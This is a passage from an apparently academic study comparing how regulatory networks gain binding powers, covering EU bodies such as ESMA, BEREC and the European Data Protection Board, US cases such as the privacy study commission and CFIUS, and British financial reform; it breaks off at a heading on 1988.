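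The political scientist John Kingdon made a more general version of this argument in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together, and that a disaster is rarely enough on its own. Thomas Birkland compared kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997). After earthquakes, Congress discussed prevention, because an organised community of scientists and engineers had proposals to offer. No comparable community worked on hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. In a 2005 article on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, the legal scholar Roberta Romano found that its corporate governance rules were largely proposals that advocates had been promoting for years, and she thought them badly matched to the scandal. On this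 view, lawmakers responding to a crisis mostly choose among ideas that are already available, and they may choose a poor one.

The American case fits these accounts well. The British case fits them less well, because no draft for a macroprudential committee existed in 2007 or even in mid-2009. Osborne's officials spent 20 months preparing the bill after the election. A British government with a majority in the Commons can take this long because it controls the timetable and can keep working on the issue after public attention has faded. An American sponsor usually has to attach the text to a larger bill that is already moving through Congress. A ready draft therefore probably matters more in Washington than in London.

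Britain can also legislate without a disaster. Bank of England (1998) describes how the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, began as an interim committee under a letter from the Chancellor in May 1997 and gained a statutory basis in an act passed the following April. A new government wanted the change, and no financial collapse preceded it. The committee cannot compel firms, so it is not a conversion, but its history shows that an interim body can get into law quickly when its sponsor controls Parliament.

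Crisis explanations still have some support. The financial crisis led governments with different legal systems to create new bodies within a few years of one another, including the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States and a European authority for securities markets. It would be odd if each place had simply happened to have sponsors at that time.

Without the financial crisis, a Conservative government might still have returned bank supervision to the Bank of England, given the party's record of opposing the 1997 system. It seems much less likely that Britain would have created a committee with powers over the whole financial system. In 2006 all three authorities were content with the memorandum, Darling defended the division of responsibilities even after the run, and the countercyclical buffer came from an international agreement on bank capital that governments reached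 in 2010 because of the crisis. In Britain, then, the crisis was probably necessary, though it also took a change of government to create a body with powers rather than a council without them.

It is harder to tell whether the American grid law depended on a visible failure. The industry's own council had wanted enforceable standards since the late 1990s, the Senate had already voted for them once, and Congress was debating energy legislation that included reliability provisions before the August 2003 blackout. Those provisions could well have passed in 2005 without the blackout, because Congress passed the larger bill for many other reasons. The blackout made them almost impossible to oppose, which protected them during two more years of bargaining, but it did not help Congress get past the dispute over the petrol additive any faster.

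## European networks of regulators that became agencies, and those that did not

The financial crisis also changed how the European Union (EU) oversees securities markets, where investors trade shares, bonds and similar assets. In 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which can fine certain firms, replaced a committee of national regulators that could not compel anyone. Europe is a good place to test explanations of why such networks gain authority, because several worked under the same EU institutions at the same time and only some became agencies with powers. Competition authorities still work through a network, and telecoms regulators kept control of theirs even though the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed replacing it with an authority.

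### How a network of regulators works

The EU writes many market rules centrally but leaves national authorities to apply them. A firm authorised in one country can often do business in all the others, so the securities regulator in Paris depends on how well its counterpart in Milan does its job.

In a network, the heads of the national regulators meet several times a year. Their staff compare cases in working groups and draft common guidelines, which the heads adopt, often by consensus. Each regulator applies the guidelines under its own national law, and nobody can punish a regulator that ignores them. Supporters of networks expect members to comply anyway to protect their professional reputation, since officials who meet regularly want their peers' respect.

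Tarrant and Kelemen (2007), in *Building the Eurocracy*, doubted that reputation is enough, because regulators often can't see what their peers are doing. During a cold spell in November 2005, wholesale gas prices in Britain rose by 400 per cent, yet the pipeline from the Continent ran at half its capacity. The British energy regulator could not find out why, because continental markets published too little data. A regulator also can't retaliate by treating the offending country's companies more harshly, because EU law forbids discrimination by nationality.

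According to Tarrant and Kelemen, the Commission would most like to regulate markets itself. Governments won't let it grow that much, so its second choice is a European agency, and it promotes networks when it can get neither. Thatcher and Coen (2008) point out in *Reshaping European Regulatory Space* that the Commission is also wary of agencies strong enough to rival it.

Governments want to keep control of their home markets, especially where the state owns the dominant company, but they also worry that other governments will protect their own firms. A protectionist government does best if everyone else obeys the rules. Some objections to a central regulator were not protectionist. Britain opposed one for telecoms in the 1990s because it feared that less competitive countries would outvote it and restrict its own regulator.

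National regulators like networks because networks give them independence from their ministries without a superior in Brussels. One telecoms official told Boeger and Corkin that a joint position allowed a regulator to "hide behind the other 26 member states" when it disagreed with its own government. *Institutional Path-dependencies in Europe's Networked Modes of Governance* draws on this and 43 other interviews with people in and around the negotiations on telecoms regulation.

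### From an informal forum to ESMA

In 1997 French and Italian regulators started the Forum of European Securities Commissions, which had no powers or secretariat and so was at step 1 of the scale. It soon looked too weak for a market that the EU was trying to open up. In 2000 EU governments appointed a committee under Alexandre Lamfalussy, a former central banker, to examine the problem. Lamfalussy called the existing system "a remarkable cocktail of Kafkaesque inefficiency that serves no one". In the committee's consultation, 45 per cent of respondents thought that national supervisors cooperated inadequately.

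Some French policymakers, including the finance minister, Laurent Fabius, wanted a European equivalent of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. British policymakers and most national regulators opposed the idea, arguing that it had no legal basis and would distract from more urgent work. As an alternative, the forum drew up a constitution for a stronger network to succeed it. The Commission created that network, the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), by its own decision in June 2001.

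CESR advised the Commission on detailed rules and issued guidelines without legal force. It had about 20 staff in Paris, paid for by its members, and no legislation behind it, so it was at step 2. Its influence still grew as it set up expert groups, adopted majority voting and wrote standards that national regulators widely followed, including one on enforcing international accounting rules. In 2004 it proposed that it be allowed to make EU-wide decisions or mediate between its members, but governments gave it no binding powers.

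In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the European Commission asked a group under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, to propose reforms. The group concluded that supervision was still mostly national and that the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) could not make regulators apply EU rules consistently. It recommended European authorities for banking, insurance and securities. The Commission proposed laws in September 2009, the European Parliament approved them a year later, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) opened in January 2011 with CESR's working structures.

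ESMA can do several things that CESR could not.

| Task | CESR, 2001–2010 | ESMA, since 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | Advised the Commission | Drafts technical standards, which become binding once the Commission adopts them |
| Guidelines | National regulators could ignore them | National regulators must comply or explain why not |
| Disputes between regulators | Could offer to mediate | Can impose a settlement in certain cases |
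| Credit rating agencies and trade repositories | Had no power over them | Registers, inspects and fines them |
| Harmful products or trading | Could share information | Can restrict or ban them temporarily, under set conditions |

ESMA reaches step 6 over credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives contracts. In 2019, for example, it fined companies in the Fitch group, one of the largest rating agencies, more than €5 million for breaching conflict-of-interest rules. In 2018 it also stopped firms throughout the EU from selling binary options, all-or-nothing bets on a price, to ordinary investors.

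National regulators, however, are still the authorities that can punish most exchanges, brokers and funds. Their heads also sit on ESMA's Board of Supervisors, which makes the agency's main decisions. CESR's members therefore kept much of their influence in the agency that replaced it, although ESMA answers to the EU institutions far more directly than CESR did and its budget goes through the Commission.

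### The short-selling ruling and the limits on delegation

EU law restricts the powers that legislators can give to an agency. The restriction dates from 1958, when the Court of Justice ruled in favour of Meroni, an Italian steel company. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let private bodies in Brussels run a levy on steelmakers. The court held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion over policy. Lawyers and officials long read this "Meroni doctrine" as a bar to strong European regulators. Before the crisis, Tarrant and Kelemen wrote that creating an agency with independent regulatory powers would require changing the EU treaties, as did Thatcher and Coen.

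Britain used the doctrine to challenge ESMA's new power over short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A 2012 regulation let ESMA restrict or ban short selling in any member state if it threatened markets or financial stability, the threat crossed borders, and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. Britain argued that deciding whether those conditions applied involved the kind of discretion the court had forbidden. It also argued that the treaty article the legislators had used, on harmonising national laws, did not allow an agency to give orders to individual firms. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, agreed on the second point.

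In January 2014 the court rejected the challenge. The regulation listed the conditions for acting, required ESMA to consult other bodies, and made any ban temporary, so judges could check whether ESMA had stayed within its limits. The court also noted that ESMA was a public body that EU legislators had created, whereas the bodies in the Meroni case were private.

The ruling loosened the limit on delegation but did not abolish it. Legislators can let an agency give binding orders to firms without changing the treaties if they define narrowly when it may do so. Broad policy choices are still reserved for the EU institutions, which is why ESMA drafts technical standards but only the Commission can adopt them. ESMA has used its short-selling power cautiously. When markets fell in March 2020, several national regulators banned short selling, while ESMA only required investors to report smaller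 short positions than before.

### The dispute over direct supervision

The Commission has tried twice to give ESMA more power. In 2019 the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed a reform that left out several of the Commission's main proposals. One would have let ESMA deal directly with some prospectuses, the documents that companies publish when they offer securities to investors. Another would have created an independent executive board to decide matters on which national regulators had conflicts of interest. Sven Giegold, who negotiated for the Greens in the Parliament, blamed governments' resistance, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reach agreement on reform*.

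In December 2025 the Commission proposed a much larger transfer. ESMA would directly supervise all providers of crypto-asset services, along with the most significant trading venues, clearing houses and securities depositories. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers in case one defaults, and depositories hold securities and transfer them between owners. An executive board of five independent members would decide individual cases, and in some cross-border cases it could instruct national regulators or the firms they supervise. National regulators could overturn its main decisions only by a large majority.

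The objections closely matched what governments stood to lose. Luxembourg, which has a large fund industry, warned of extra complexity and cost, while Italy's finance minister called direct supervision "a bit premature" because ESMA lacked experience and capacity (Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from EU countries to plan for enhanced market supervision*). Another objection had less to do with protecting domestic firms. If a clearing house failed under ESMA's supervision, its home country could still have to pay for the rescue. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) set out this mismatch for ministers in April.

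In May 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain proposed limiting ESMA's supervision to significant crypto firms and phasing in the transfer of powers (Roux, 2026, *EU's largest economies lead push for market integration compromise*). In September, Euronews reported that Germany was shielding parts of Deutsche Börse, the group that runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, from EU oversight (*Germany shields parts of Deutsche Börse from EU oversight*, 2026).

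EU finance ministers agreed on the main elements of their position on 9 October. They accepted ESMA supervision of the most significant cross-border trading venues and of major clearing houses and depositories, but would move only the largest cross-border crypto firms to ESMA straight away. They also accepted an executive board, but left rules, strategy and the budget with the board of national regulators (The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026)). Luxembourg's fund industry was relieved that its supervision would not move to ESMA, according to Tageblatt's *„Wir wurden gehört“* (2026).

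In early December the Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a wider transfer that would cover every clearing house and depository in the EU (The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026)). The two sides still have to negotiate a final text. If either version becomes law, ESMA will gain far more firms to supervise than it did in 2011, this time without a financial collapse prompting the change.

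### Competition authorities kept their network

The European Competition Network dates from a 2003 regulation that reorganised the enforcement of EU law against cartels and abuses of market power. Until then, firms had notified the Commission of agreements that might restrict competition, and only the Commission could exempt them. The regulation ended notification and had national authorities enforce the same EU rules alongside the Commission. The network lets them share information, divide up cases and avoid contradictory decisions. In 2006, its members endorsed a model programme for reducing the fines of companies that confess to a cartel.

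The European Competition Network has no power over firms, but the Commission does. It can investigate companies and fine them, and if it opens a case, national authorities must drop theirs. National authorities must also inform the Commission at least 30 days before they order a firm to end an infringement. The Commission therefore already had most of what it might have wanted from an agency, and an independent competition agency would have been a rival. In 1997 it rejected the idea of creating one.

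A directive adopted in December 2018 strengthened the enforcement of competition law by requiring every country to give its competition authority adequate independence, resources and powers to investigate and fine. These authorities are the network's members, but the network itself gained no powers, so it has not converted on the report's scale.

### Telecoms regulators turned an authority into BEREC

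Telecoms regulators formed an informal group in 1997, when some in the Commission already wanted a European regulator and most governments did not. In 2002 the Commission set up an official network, the European Regulators Group, to advise it. The regulators also kept the informal group, with practically the same members, so that they could meet without the Commission.

By 2007 the Commission was complaining that national regulators treated similar problems differently. Tarrant and Kelemen report that the Commission first offered to hand its own powers to the official network if the members would take binding decisions by majority vote, but that they refused. In November 2007 the Commission proposed a European telecoms authority and a Commission veto over the remedies that national regulators impose on dominant companies.

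Soon after the Commission opened its review in 2005, the regulators settled their differences and agreed on a two-page paper that rejected a central agency. They proposed a network with a small secretariat instead, and national regulators and the Commission would have to take the network's opinions into "utmost account". A standing project team followed the negotiations, the chair of the regulators' group briefed members of the Parliament, and individual regulators lobbied their own ministries. According to Boeger and Corkin, many of the Parliament's amendments closely resembled the group's suggestions. Regulators also told them that a few colleagues had spent a weekend in 2009 rewriting a compromise text that governments then accepted. Boeger and Corkin could not confirm this from outside sources, and regulators made up the largest share of their interviewees, so the account may exaggerate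 the regulators' part.

The result was the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), which a 2009 regulation created with a small support office. The heads of the national regulators run it and decide by a two-thirds majority. The Commission attends without a vote, and the 2009 reform let the Commission review national remedies but not veto them. BEREC gained a basis in statute but no power to give orders to firms, which puts it at step 3. The telecoms case shows that a body's own members can prevent conversion, especially if they agree early and lawmakers rely on their expertise.

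### Aviation authorities gave way to an agency

National aviation authorities had cooperated since 1970 in a body that became the Joint Aviation Authorities. They wrote common safety requirements and examined new aircraft together, but each country still had to put the requirements into its own law and issue its own certificate. Manufacturers wanted one European certificate and a single counterpart to the US Federal Aviation Administration.

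In 2002 the EU created what is now the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which began work in September 2003. EASA certifies aircraft designs for the whole EU, and airlines cannot fly a manufacturer's aircraft until its design is certified. The Joint Aviation Authorities, the network that EASA succeeded, closed in 2009. This is a clear case of a network being replaced by an agency with formal authority, and unlike the creation of ESMA, it did not depend on a crisis.

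### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation is functional need, meaning that governments create agencies when a market crosses borders and separate national decisions become too burdensome. Aviation fits well, since an aircraft design needs only one thorough examination. But functional need explains timing poorly. The Lamfalussy committee described much the same weaknesses in 2000 as de Larosière's group did in 2009, yet the first report led to a network and the second to an agency. Nor does it explain why telecoms got a weaker body, even though the Commission complained of the same inconsistency there. Tarrant and Kelemen add that governments may not feel the need at all, because equal terms of competition help companies entering a market but not a government that owns the established company.

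**Bargaining over who holds power.** Tarrant and Kelemen argue instead that governments resist a strong agency when its decisions would benefit some countries at the expense of others. In 1998 the state owned more than a quarter of the main telephone company in 13 of the 15 member states, and the Commission got no powers to implement the telecoms rules. By 2002 that was true of only eight, and the Commission got a limited veto. In post and rail, where states still owned nearly all the main operators, the Commission had no powers over competitors' access to the networks. Tarrant and Kelemen concede that ownership is a crude measure, and comparing only a handful of sectors cannot rule out other causes.

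The argument also helps to explain which firms ESMA supervises. The largest credit rating agencies originated in the United States, so few European governments had a national champion to protect. That is not true of exchanges and funds, which governments fought over hardest in 2026. But competition policy does not fit the argument well. Decisions on cartels and mergers can hurt a country's largest companies, yet in the 1960s governments gave the Commission powers to fine firms for cartels. Bargaining also does not explain why governments accepted a securities agency in 2010 after refusing one in 2001, unless the crisis changed what they thought they would lose.

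In a 2015 article, Michael Blauberger and Berthold Rittberger disputed the claim that politics rather than function explains the choice between networks and agencies. Tarrant and Kelemen defended it in *Reconceptualizing European Union regulatory networks* (2017). The two explanations are hard to separate because a government that would lose from a European agency is also likely to say that the agency is unnecessary.

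Thatcher and Coen traced the regulation of securities, telecoms and energy through several rounds of reform and found gradual layering, with each round building on the bodies already there. Existing regulators shaped their successors and blocked more radical plans. This 2008 account fits the creation of BEREC in 2009 well. Energy regulators followed the same path. An EU agency replaced their official network in 2011, while their older informal council continued alongside the agency.

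Layering explains aviation less well, because the old body disappeared. It also gives little reason to expect a change as large as the one in 2011, when ESMA gained the power to overrule national regulators and fine firms. Thatcher and Coen had cited opposition from national regulators as one reason such strong agencies were not appearing. They were right about the form ESMA took, though, because the same regulators still vote on its main decisions.

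**The crisis as an opening for EU institutions.** Some scholars argue that the Commission and some governments found CESR too independent and used the financial crisis to bring it under control. The competition network had remained under the Commission's control, so nobody needed to replace it. Official documents and nine interviews with insiders support parts of this account. Several interviewees thought ESMA would not have existed in 2011 without the crisis, and some described CESR as a political player in its own right.

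The insiders were looking back about ten years, so their agreement on the crisis is more useful than their views about motives. The control argument also doesn't easily explain why two sister committees, for banking and insurance regulators, became agencies on the same day as CESR. Either they had slipped out of control as well, or CESR's independence was not decisive. The Commission also wanted control in telecoms, but governments refused, so wanting it isn't enough. And if EU institutions meant to take control of securities regulation in 2011, they did so incompletely, because the Commission was still asking for an independent executive board in 2025.

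The crisis therefore best explains when ESMA replaced CESR, while bargaining explains more about which firms ESMA could supervise. But a network can become an agency without a crisis, as happened in aviation. Europe's data protection authorities are another useful case because their network also gained binding powers.

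## How data protection authorities won powers for their own network

Data protection authorities enforce the rules on how companies and governments use personal information. In Europe they began as separate national or regional offices and held informal conferences from 1979. Since 2018 they have sat together on the European Data Protection Board, which can order one of its members to raise a company's fine. Telecoms regulators used their influence to stop the EU creating a stronger authority, whereas data protection authorities pressed for European legislation. Some of them could also stop personal data from leaving their country, which gave them unusual leverage.

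### The first authorities and their conferences

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970 and appointed a commissioner to oversee how its own offices used computers. The commissioner could investigate and advise but not give orders. Sweden went further in 1973, requiring anyone who kept a computerised register of people to get a licence from its Data Inspection Board, and separate permission before sending the data abroad. France followed in 1978 with a national commission, the CNIL, which covered both government and business.

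Legislators in several countries restricted exports of personal data because they feared that companies would otherwise move their files to "data havens" with weak rules. The restrictions gave data protection authorities a point at which they could make firms comply, which is the fifth candidate condition for conversion.

From 1979 the heads of these authorities met every year at an international conference. It could pass resolutions but had no powers, which put it at step 1 of the scale. In 1983 Berlin's commissioner started a group on telecommunications within the conference. It too has issued only recommendations, according to *International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications (Berlin Group)*, a page from Poland's authority, UODO.

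### Who was behind the 1995 directive?

In 1989 five of the European Community's twelve members, including Italy and Belgium, still had no data protection law. That year the carmaker Fiat wanted to send personnel records from France to its head office in Turin. The CNIL allowed the transfer only after the Italian company signed a contract promising to follow French standards. The Schengen agreement would remove border checks and let police forces share files. In November 1991 data protection commissioners from eight countries met in The Hague and declared that it should not take effect without adequate privacy laws, as Statewatch's *Privacy protection needed* (1992) reported. Belgium passed its law a year later.

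*Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (Newman 2008) argues that national data protection authorities were the driving force behind the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The European Commission, powerful member states and industry had all resisted common rules, which makes it hard to explain the directive as the work of governments or EU institutions. The national authorities had expertise, legal powers granted by their own legislatures, and close ties to one another. In a book published the same year, Newman describes how they threatened to block data flows between European companies and governments unless protection improved everywhere. Such blocks would have undermined the Community's effort to complete its single market by the end of 1992, for example by preventing a bank from sending a customer's file from Paris to Milan.

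Accounts that give the Commission more credit explain the directive by the needs of the single market. Ulf Brühann, a Commission official who worked on the directive, traces it to national laws and to earlier initiatives by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Council of Europe in his history for Revue française d'administration publique's *La protection des données personnelles* (1999). When governments agreed their common position in February 1995, they too justified the law by the need for personal data to move freely, according to CORDIS's *Council adopts common position on protection of personal data Directive*. On this view, the single market would have needed common rules whatever the data protection authorities did.

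The timing fits both accounts. The European Parliament had been asking for legislation since the 1970s, but the Commission proposed it only in 1990, when the single market was close and the French authority had begun to block transfers. The content of the directive fits Newman's account better. The directive forbade national authorities from stopping transfers within the Community, which would have been enough if the Commission had cared only about the free flow of data. It also required every member state to have an independent authority with powers to investigate and intervene. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible. The single market made the threat of blocked transfers more serious, and that threat helped to make stronger protection a condition of free movement. It is hard to conclude more from the history of a single law.

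Business has a weaker claim to credit for the network's powers. Multinational companies stood to gain from one set of rules instead of a dozen, but Newman counts industry among the opponents.

The authorities' success also weakened them, because the directive guaranteed the free movement of data inside the EU and they could no longer threaten to interrupt it. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, describes the disputes that followed. The authorities failed to stop the Safe Harbour agreement of 2000, which let American companies receive Europeans' data, or a 2006 directive that made telecoms companies store customers' records for at least six months. The EU's Court of Justice later struck down both. The authorities did better in 2003, when the United States demanded detailed information on airline passengers. By issuing public statements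 and lobbying the Parliament, they pushed the Commission into a compromise. These results support Newman's claim that the power to block transfers had mattered, since the authorities had less influence without it, though they still had some.

### From an advisory group to the Board

Article 29 of the directive set up a working party of the national authorities, known as the Article 29 Working Party. It was at step 3 of the scale because it existed in law but could only issue opinions and recommendations. Its report on 1998 names Peter Hustinx, the head of the Dutch authority, as chairman and records that the Commission supplied the secretariat. Even this limited status was useful. A later conference of European commissioners, in a statement on the website of the Italian authority, the Garante, noted that the Working Party had a permanent secretariat, regular meetings in Brussels and translation.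 The commissioners had no such joint forum for police matters, which the directive did not cover.

Many companies took the Working Party's opinions seriously because the officials who wrote them also enforced national law. But an authority that disagreed with an opinion could ignore it, and so could a company whose home authority took a relaxed view.

In January 2012 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would apply directly in every country and let national authorities fine companies up to 2 per cent of their worldwide income. It also proposed a European Data Protection Board to succeed the Working Party. The Board would have given opinions, while the Commission would have had the power to intervene in national cases, including by suspending an authority's decision.

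The authorities welcomed most of the proposal but objected to the Commission's role in individual cases. They had little leverage, and Rossi argues that companies were winning in the Parliament until June 2013. Facebook's lobbying team, for example, included a former German member of the Parliament and a former British MP. Then Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American surveillance. Rossi counted articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers from the five largest EU countries and found that coverage tripled. The Parliament turned against the companies and voted for stricter rules in March 2014.

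Snowden's revelations explain the GDPR's strictness better than they explain the Board's binding powers. People angry about surveillance had no particular view on who should settle a dispute between the Irish and French authorities, but national governments did. Janciute's thesis on the reform finds that national authorities made many gains at the expense of the role first planned for the Commission, and attributes this partly to governments' concern for their sovereignty. Governments that did not want the Commission to decide individual cases could accept a board of their own regulators. The final regulation created such a board, raised the maximum fine to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, and took effect in May 2018.

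### How the Board settles a dispute

Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European base. For many of the largest technology companies, that country is Ireland. Authorities in other countries whose residents are affected can object to the lead authority's decision, and if the authorities can't agree, the Board decides.

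1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft overlooks a violation or that the proposed fine is too low.
3. The lead authority either revises the draft, which the others have two weeks to review, or refers the dispute to the Board.
4. The heads of all the national authorities, together with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, decide by a two-thirds majority. They have one month, or two if the case is complex. After that a simple majority is enough, and the chair breaks a tie. The Commission attends but does not vote.
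5. The lead authority has one month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

The best-known early case concerned WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, then called Facebook. In December 2018 the Irish Data Protection Commission began to investigate whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including people who did not use the service but whose numbers were in a user's phone. On 24 December 2020 the Irish authority sent its draft decision to the other authorities, according to the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB adopts Art. 65 decision regarding WhatsApp Ireland* (2021). The draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected, in part because they thought this too little for so serious a violation affecting so many people, according to *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*, from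 BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry.

The Irish authority revised its draft but could not persuade the others. It invited WhatsApp to comment in April 2021 and referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June, according to a summary by the law firm Erdem & Erdem. On 28 July the Board found further violations and told the Irish authority to take all the violations into account when calculating the fine. The Irish authority had planned to count only the most serious one. In the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the authority describes "a clear instruction" to reassess and increase the amount. The final fine was €225 million, 4.5 to 7.5 times what Ireland had proposed.

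The Irish authority, not the Board, used its own statutory power to fine WhatsApp. Like Britain's Financial Policy Committee, the Board gives orders to regulators, so it reaches step 6 of the scale only through its members.

### The Board's record and the courts

From 2020 to 2023 the Board settled nine disputes in this way, most of them over draft decisions by the Irish authority. The four below show how much the Board could change a fine.

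| Case | Irish proposal | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late notice of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In the Twitter case, the Board dismissed several of its members' objections and required only a higher fine. It can also act urgently. In October 2023, at Norway's request, it ordered a ban across the European Economic Area on some of Meta's targeted advertising. In the largest Irish cases since then, including fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025, no authority objected to the draft decision. Perhaps the Irish authority had learned what the others would accept, which would mean that the Board now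 influences cases that never reach it. These drafts may also have been easier to agree on.

Both the Irish authority and the companies have challenged the Board in court. In December 2022 the Board told the Irish authority to open a further investigation into Meta, and the authority sued, arguing that the Board had no power to direct its inquiries. The EU's General Court ruled for the Board in January 2025.

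WhatsApp asked the courts to annul the Board's 2021 decision. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case, on the grounds that the decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge the Irish decision before an Irish court. The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that order on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*. It held that the decision directly affected WhatsApp, because it was final as far as the Board was concerned and left the Irish authority no room to change the result. The judges sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the rules. Pingen, in *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*, notes that the ruling came from the Grand Chamber, which hears the court's more important cases.

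The ruling left the Board less protected, because companies can now challenge its decisions directly in court. It also confirmed that those decisions bind the national authorities, whereas the Working Party's opinions did not.

### The American board that became a study commission

The United States considered a privacy regulator at about the same time as Europe. In 1974 Senator Sam Ervin, who had chaired the Senate's Watergate inquiry, introduced a bill for a Federal Privacy Board with power over federal agencies, state and local governments and private companies. The board could have investigated violations and ordered organisations to stop them, which would have put it at step 6.

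In support of covering the private sector, the American Civil Liberties Union told senators that the five largest credit-reporting companies kept files on 54 million people, and that a medical bureau serving life insurers held information on 13 million. Almost all business representatives opposed the idea and warned that consumers would bear the cost. Alan Westin, a leading scholar of privacy, also thought it impractical to register and regulate many tens of thousands of files.

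By September the senators had reduced the board to a five-member commission that could investigate, demand documents and publish its findings, but not give orders. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), senators thought they had too little evidence to justify broad regulatory powers, preferred to let individuals sue, and expected industry to cooperate. They also hoped that agencies would listen to the commission, knowing that Congress might give it more powers later.

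President Gerald Ford opposed even this version. On 9 October, in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), he rejected a separate body that would "second guess citizens and agencies" and said he would rather make agencies answerable in court. His aide Donald Rumsfeld (1974), in *Presidential Statement on Pending General Privacy Legislation*, had advised him to release the statement that day to influence the bill. The House of Representatives had passed a bill with no commission. Congressional staff settled the differences in the last days of the session by agreeing on a seven-member, two-year Privacy Protection Study Commission.

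Ford's officials were still dissatisfied. Ken Cole (1974), in *S. 3418*, called the final bill a lost opportunity but advised Ford to sign it. He also reported that no department had ever been enthusiastic about it. In the same file, the budget office wrote that it would have preferred no commission and that it opposed the commission's subpoena power. The subpoena power put the commission at step 4, although a draft of Ford's signing statement described its functions as "purely advisory".

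The study commission started work in June 1975 and reported in July 1977. It made 162 recommendations, including a permanent independent body to monitor and investigate privacy matters (Relyea 2005, *Privacy Protection*). Members of Congress introduced about 200 bills based on the report. The most important one, on insurance and medical records, failed at the end of the 1980 session, after the commission had closed, and its defeat discouraged further attempts for several years. A civil liberties board that Congress created in 2004 had no subpoena power, and by May 2005 it still had no members.

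According to *Who's Protecting Your Personal Data?* (Egri-Thomas, 2025), the United States still had no general federal privacy law and no data protection agency. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, does some privacy enforcement. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion, more than any GDPR fine issued by 2025. But it must usually show that a company misled or unfairly harmed its customers, or broke an earlier settlement.

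If Newman is right, we would expect this difference. France created a permanent authority six months after the American commission reported, and within a dozen years that authority was blocking data transfers and pressing for European law. In the United States, no official had both the power and a continuing reason to do the same. The comparison can't settle the matter, though, because Ford and many legislators preferred lawsuits to regulators anyway, and no foreign privacy agency could interrupt trade between American states.

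### What members could lend to their network

The European authorities benefited from their national powers twice. Before 1995, governments and the Commission took them seriously because they could stop data transfers. Since 2018, the Board has relied on its members' powers, because it cannot inspect or fine companies itself but can bind the national authorities that do. A network whose members had no powers would have had no leverage and no one to carry out its decisions.

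National powers alone do not lead regulators to accept binding decisions by majority vote, since telecoms regulators had such powers and refused. Data protection authorities probably accepted majority voting because of where the companies they regulated were based. A telecoms regulator dealt mostly with networks in its own country, so majority voting could only take decisions away from it. The GDPR had already moved many important data protection cases to a single lead authority, so a vote on the Board was the main way for the German or French authorities to influence a decision about a company based in Dublin.

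The Board's dependence on its members also limits it. It normally has no dispute to settle until the lead authority sends a draft decision, which took Ireland two years in the WhatsApp case. In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations, but most of its rules apply only from 2027.

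## A committee attached to a power the president holds: foreign investment review in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of nine senior officials under the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign takeovers and investments for national security risks. It began in 1975 with no authority over companies. In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to stop a foreign company from buying an American one, and President Ronald Reagan assigned the committee to administer it. The committee relied on this presidential power for almost twenty years, unlike the European Data Protection Board, which relies on powers its own members hold. Two later laws wrote the committee itself into statute and widened its reach.

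### Ten meetings in five years

In the mid-1970s, oil-exporting countries were rapidly buying American shares and bonds, and some members of Congress wanted limits. President Gerald Ford created the committee by executive order in May 1975. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, the aim was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions".

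The order, the White House's *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975), directed the committee to study trends, advise on consultations with foreign governments, review investments with major implications for the national interest and consider new legislation. It did not change any department's existing powers. Some observers doubted that agencies could lawfully collect the data the order required, so Congress passed a law in 1976 that let the president collect it. The committee stayed at step 1 of the scale, and between 1975 and 1980 it met only ten times.

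The committee became busier in the 1980s, mostly because the Defense Department asked it to review particular deals. In 1983 a Japanese company tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel. The Defense Department classified the metals, which went into military aircraft, and the buyer withdrew. The department could object through the committee, but it obstructed the deal by using its own power to classify.

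### 1988: Congress gives the president a power

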